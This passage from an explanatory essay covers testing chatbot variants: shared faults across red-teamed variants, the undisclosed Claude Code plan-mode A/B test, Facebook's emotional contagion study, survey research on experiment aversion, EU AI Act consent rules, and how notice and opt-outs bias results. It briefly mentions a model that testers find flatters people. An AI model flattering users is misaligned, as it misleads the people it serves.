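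Suppose half of a variant's 10% risk comes from its own faults and half from a fault that all the variants share. If the checks catch 95% of the first kind and 50% of the second, the remaining risks are 0.25% and 2.5%. About nine tenths of the remaining risk is then shared, so the portfolio protects against a much smaller share of the risk than it seemed to before testing.

Checking every variant also takes work, and a developer may be tempted to check one and assume the rest are similar. Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5 applies its finding on malicious attacks against agents "by extension" to Fable 5. That can be sensible for closely related models, but a developer who assumes they respond alike to an attack can't also count them as independent protection against it. If there are only enough testers to examine one variant thoroughly, splitting them among four may make every examination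 shallow. The testers could look for different faults in each variant and then try every successful attack on all four, so that the developer can fix a weakness found in one variant in the others before release.

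## Consent: surveys, disputes and law

In March 2026 a paying user of Claude Code discovered that Anthropic was testing several versions of the tool's plan mode, in which the agent writes a plan for approval before changing any code. The strictest version allowed only short plans. In *Please do not A/B test my workflow*, the user, ramoz (2026), objected that a professional tool had changed without notice. An Anthropic engineer replied publicly, explained the aim of the test and ended it. The user later corrected parts of the post.

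Commenters on the forum Hacker News disagreed about the post. One thought it went too far in comparing the test with Meta's experiments, but also thought it unacceptable to make a model much less effective for a test. Another pointed out that hidden variants spoil customers' own research. If a firm tries Claude Code with eight programmers and two of them get the strict version, a disappointing result may reflect Anthropic's test more than the product. A third commenter said, without giving data, that large companies run about 10,000 experiments at once, many of them to improve things like loading time. Someone who works at such companies replied, also without data, that over 90% of tests aim for short-term value.

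Anthropic had announced its cut to Claude Code's default reasoning effort ten days earlier, but its account of that change mentions no control group. The plan-mode users were part of a comparison but were not notified.

### Facebook's emotional contagion study

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns a study that Facebook published in 2014. For one week in January 2012, the company changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds to test whether emotions spread between friends. Some people saw fewer positive posts and others saw fewer negative ones. Whenever a feed loaded, each post of the chosen kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. Control groups lost posts at random instead. The researchers counted the emotional words in people's own posts.

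People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand, an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting an effect that small takes 40,000 people per group. But a small average effect doesn't prove the test was harmless, because the average would be the same if everyone had shifted slightly or if one person in fifty had shifted by a full standard deviation and nobody else had changed.

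*Emotional Contagion*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, identifies two main objections to Facebook's experiment on its users' emotions. Participants had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms of service, and nobody outside the company had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. The journal that published the study soon added an *Editorial Expression of Concern* about informed consent and the chance to opt out. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler analysed readers' comments on news articles about the study. They argue that researchers, technology workers and the public understand such experiments differently, which helps explain why the anger surprised the people involved.

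Publicity may also change opinions. Schechter and Bravo-Lillo (2014), in *Using Ethical-Response Surveys to Identify Sources of Disapproval and Concern*, asked 3,539 paid online workers about five experiments, one of them based on Facebook's. People who already knew of the Facebook study responded very differently from those who didn't, so the analysis focused on the 2,102 who didn't. Reactions to a famous scandal are therefore a poor guide to how users would judge an ordinary test.

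### Objecting to the test or to its contents

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the first, each participant read about one decision by a hospital director who wanted doctors to follow a checklist that could prevent deadly infections. The director either printed the checklist on every doctor's badge, put it on posters, or randomly assigned patients to one or the other. Participants rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). Badges averaged 3.93, posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. A later study found the same pattern among healthcare workers.

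People's explanations were inconsistent. None of the descriptions mentioned consent, but across four of the studies, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that patients hadn't consented or received notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy.

*Critical Condition*, by Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, reaches the opposite conclusion, based on six studies of company decisions. When people accepted every policy in a test, they also accepted the test, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they found a policy unacceptable, they objected to the test too, but less strongly than to the policy. In Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Simonsohn gives the example of an employer that wants its staff to exercise. People accept a test of paying staff €5 for going to the gym, but not a test of fining them for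 staying away, because they dislike the fine.

Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2018) also registered a plan for a study close to a developer's situation. They would ask 1,000 regular Amazon customers about a change to product recommendations. Amazon would recommend either the best-rated items or the most profitable ones, and would choose between them by an experiment or by a simple decision. Some participants would also learn which version they had received, to test whether getting the worse one made the experiment less acceptable.

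Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argue that much of the conflict comes from a statistical mistake. For example, a test might compare a dessert containing dairy with one containing peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30%, but the test is unacceptable to 60%, even if nobody dislikes experiments.

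Meyer and colleagues' published figures for seven other scenarios fit this explanation well. The fourth column is the sum of the objections to the two policies.

| Scenario | Object to A | Object to B | A + B | Object to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 24.3% | 21.2% |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5% | 19.0% | 30.5% | 28.0% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 38.8% | 36.8% |
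| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 19.3% | 16.7% |
| Reducing poverty | 24.0% | 10.7% | 34.7% | 35.0% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 39.9% | 31.7% |
| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 39.5% | 21.9% |

In every scenario, more people objected to the test than to either policy, but almost never more than the two policies' objectors combined. Different people rated each option, so the table can't show how far those two groups overlap. Dietvorst and colleagues estimated the overlap from a new survey of 99 people. On that basis, the tests were rated about the same on average (3.48) as each person's less acceptable policy (3.44).

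The explanation doesn't account for the hospital checklist result, where the experiment scored more than a point below either policy. Dietvorst and colleagues object to the scenario because only the description of the experiment reveals that the director has two ways to save lives and gives each patient just one.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then asked each of 1,955 people to rate all three options, and compared the test with the policy that person liked less. The test still scored lower in four of five scenarios. Two of those four, genetic testing and retirement plans, were among the seven in which the reanalysis had found no aversion. In the fifth scenario, self-driving cars, the test scored higher.

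Overall, 24% of people objected to the test but not to either policy, which is good evidence that some people dislike tests as such. Although 44% ranked the test worst of the three options, 37% ranked it best. In a scenario where walk-in patients get one of two approved blood-pressure drugs, 59% ranked the test best, even though it had the lowest average rating.

The size of the effect also depends on how researchers describe the test. Mažar (2023) challenged these findings in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that Mažar's direct replication reproduced the effect perfectly. The six looser versions that didn't reproduce it changed many details at once, including the number of questions and hospitals, so nobody can tell which change mattered.

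What people say about a test may also differ from what they choose. In *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025) asked people about a German programme that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. Only 39% of participants picked an experiment as the morally most appropriate way to run it, but 61% picked one when asked what they would do themselves or want a policymaker to do. In a separate group of 500 people, who knew that their choice could decide what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the experiment.

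However, they were choosing for other people, and some could expect to earn money later by predicting the results accurately. A household in the trial might have felt differently. For a chatbot developer, the study shows that people will accept a test whose benefits they can see, but it doesn't show that they would agree to take part.

The two sides therefore disagree about a minority of people. Both would expect users to reject a test with an unacceptable variant, and would probably expect them to object to plans cut too short for programmers to use. Simonsohn advises companies to survey users about each variant first, and then not to be afraid to tell them about the test.

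### Is a full release an experiment too?

Michelle Meyer, who led the first set of surveys, calls the preference for untested policies over tests the "A/B illusion". In an article for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2015), she argues that running a test without consent is sometimes more ethical than following one's intuition and giving everyone the same thing. Collins, in *Please experiment on us*, quotes her and Christopher Chabris, who point out that companies "experiment" on people whenever they introduce a product without knowing its consequences. When Facebook launched its News Feed, for example, it had no idea how the feature would affect people's moods. A release to everyone exposes more people than a test does, and without a control group the company may never learn how the release affected them.

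This argument is strong when the company would otherwise have released the change to everyone, and weaker when it would have left the product alone. About a third of the ideas Microsoft tested made things significantly worse. If Microsoft would otherwise have released them all, its tests spared most users a worse product. If it would have released none without a test, the people in those tests bore a risk they would not otherwise have faced. Someone who was happy with the old plan mode will naturally compare the test with no change.

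Meyer and colleagues also limit their argument to cases where neither option is objectionable or clearly better. A developer whose own testers think a new model flatters people has a reason to prefer the old one.

*Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* sets out another objection from critics of randomisation, that it treats equal people unequally. If two households are equally poor, it is hard to justify giving money to only one. In trials in Kenya and South Africa, some people in the control groups thought the division unfair, and there is some evidence that such divisions cause resentment and even conflict. Most chatbot variants differ by much less than a cash payment, but a programmer who pays the same subscription as a colleague and gets a worse tool has a similar complaint. When a bandit algorithm explores, some groups of users can also bear more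 of the burden than others.

Any randomised test treats users unequally, but a developer can announce the test. A developer can also secretly change a product for everyone without running a test. Telling users would have answered much of the complaint about plan mode, though not the complaint that the strict version was worse.

### What the law requires

US federal rules on human research, known as the Common Rule, generally don't cover ordinary product tests. An article on the medical site KevinMD (2014) explains that the rules define research as work meant to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and product tests aren't meant to do that. Facebook's study attracted criticism because the company tried to answer a scientific question and published the answer. This gives companies a poor incentive, because a company that manipulates users' emotions for its own purposes and doesn't publish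 the results faces fewer questions.

The EU's AI Act has explicit consent rules, but they cover a narrow group of tests. They apply to AI systems for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, education, credit and policing, when a company tries a system on real people before putting it on the market. Outside the official test schemes called regulatory sandboxes, Articles 60 and 61 require the company to

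- submit a test plan to the national authority for approval and register the test
- explain the purpose, duration and possible inconvenience to participants, and get their informed consent beforehand
- let them withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage, and have their personal data deleted
- protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability
- make sure that staff can reverse or disregard the system's decisions
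- finish within six months, with one possible extension of six more.

Police may test a system without consent if asking for it would defeat the test, but the test must not harm the people involved.

An ordinary chatbot is not on the list of high-risk uses, so these articles would not have required Anthropic to ask anyone about plan mode. They also cover systems that aren't yet on the market, whereas most A/B tests compare versions of a product already in use. EU data protection law applies to the personal data these tests collect, but consent is only one of the legal grounds for processing it.

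One commenter on ramoz's post thought an undeclared test in hiring would be ethically horrendous and a legal nightmare for the client. A firm that turns a general chatbot into a tool for screening applicants can take on the duties of a high-risk provider under the Act. If the chatbot's developer then tests variants without telling the firm, the tool may treat two applicants for the same job differently, and the firm may not know why.

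The Act set 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, including for the consent rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. It did not propose postponing the consent rules, which are in a separate chapter.

### Notice, refusal and exclusion

Developers can go further than the law requires, but each way of involving users affects the results.

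Telling users that they have a new model changes how they judge it. Some will look for faults, and others will be pleased to have it. Suppose the new model cuts the rate of bad ratings by 0.5 percentage points, but the label makes users more critical and raises the rate by 0.3. The test will then show an improvement of only 0.2 points. Giving both groups the same notice, that they may have either version, removes most of this bias. A developer can measure the remaining bias by also keeping a small control group that gets no notice.

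*An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* suggests telling participants afterwards when advance notice would distort the results. That would suit tests of minor changes. If the developer also told each customer which variant they had received and when, a firm studying its own programmers could correct its figures. But nobody can refuse a test that has already ended, so telling people afterwards is a poor substitute for consent when a variant might do serious harm.

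An opt-out distorts the data least if people use it before the developer assigns them to a model. The two groups are then comparable, and the result applies to everyone who stayed in. If 2% of users opt out, and the new model would have affected them 5 percentage points differently from the rest, the average effect on all users would differ from the measured effect by only 0.1 points.

Leaving midway is harder to handle. Suppose 10% of people on the control mark an answer as bad, and a tenth of the people on the new model dislike it so much that they switch back. If 40% of those who switch would have marked an answer as bad, and 9% of those who stay do, the new model's true rate is 12.1%. Someone who compares only the people who stayed will see 9% against the control's 10% and conclude that the new model is better.

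Counting everyone in their original group keeps the groups comparable, but it measures a model that people can leave, and the developer may later release it without that option. The number of people who leave is often more informative, provided that the control group has the same exit button. Offering an exit during a test also helps because users who press the button report a problem that the ratings might miss.

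A developer can limit the test to users who opt in and still randomly assign half of them to the control group. If 5% of 10 million users sign up, each group has 250,000 people, enough to detect a change of about 0.24 percentage points in a 10% rate. The comparison is valid for volunteers but may be wrong for everybody else. If a model improves the rate by 1 point for the volunteers and worsens it by 0.5 points for the other 95%, the test will favour a model that makes the overall rate about 0.4 points worse.

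Meyer and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for experiments may be unusually fond of research, and that those who dislike experiments are more likely to drop out. The opt-in phase that OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update would have the same weakness. Volunteers are more useful for finding faults than for estimating averages. They can use a risky variant first, and a random sample of ordinary users can follow once the worst faults are gone.

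Minors and people in crisis have a strong claim to be excluded, because they may not be able to give meaningful consent and a bad answer could hurt them more. A developer can exclude minors without biasing the results if it knows their ages before the test begins. But a crisis often begins during the test, and the new model may be part of the cause. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 people on the control start talking about suicide, compared with 15 on the new model. If the developer drops all of them from the data, it will miss the five extra cases.

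A developer should move vulnerable people to whichever model is safest for them, which may not be the old one, and keep counting them in their original group. If it excludes them from a test, it will know least about how the new model responds to them, and a full release would then reach them all at once. Before a full release, clinicians and child-safety specialists could review the new model's answers to such conversations in a shadow test, while the people themselves stay on a model the specialists have already checked.
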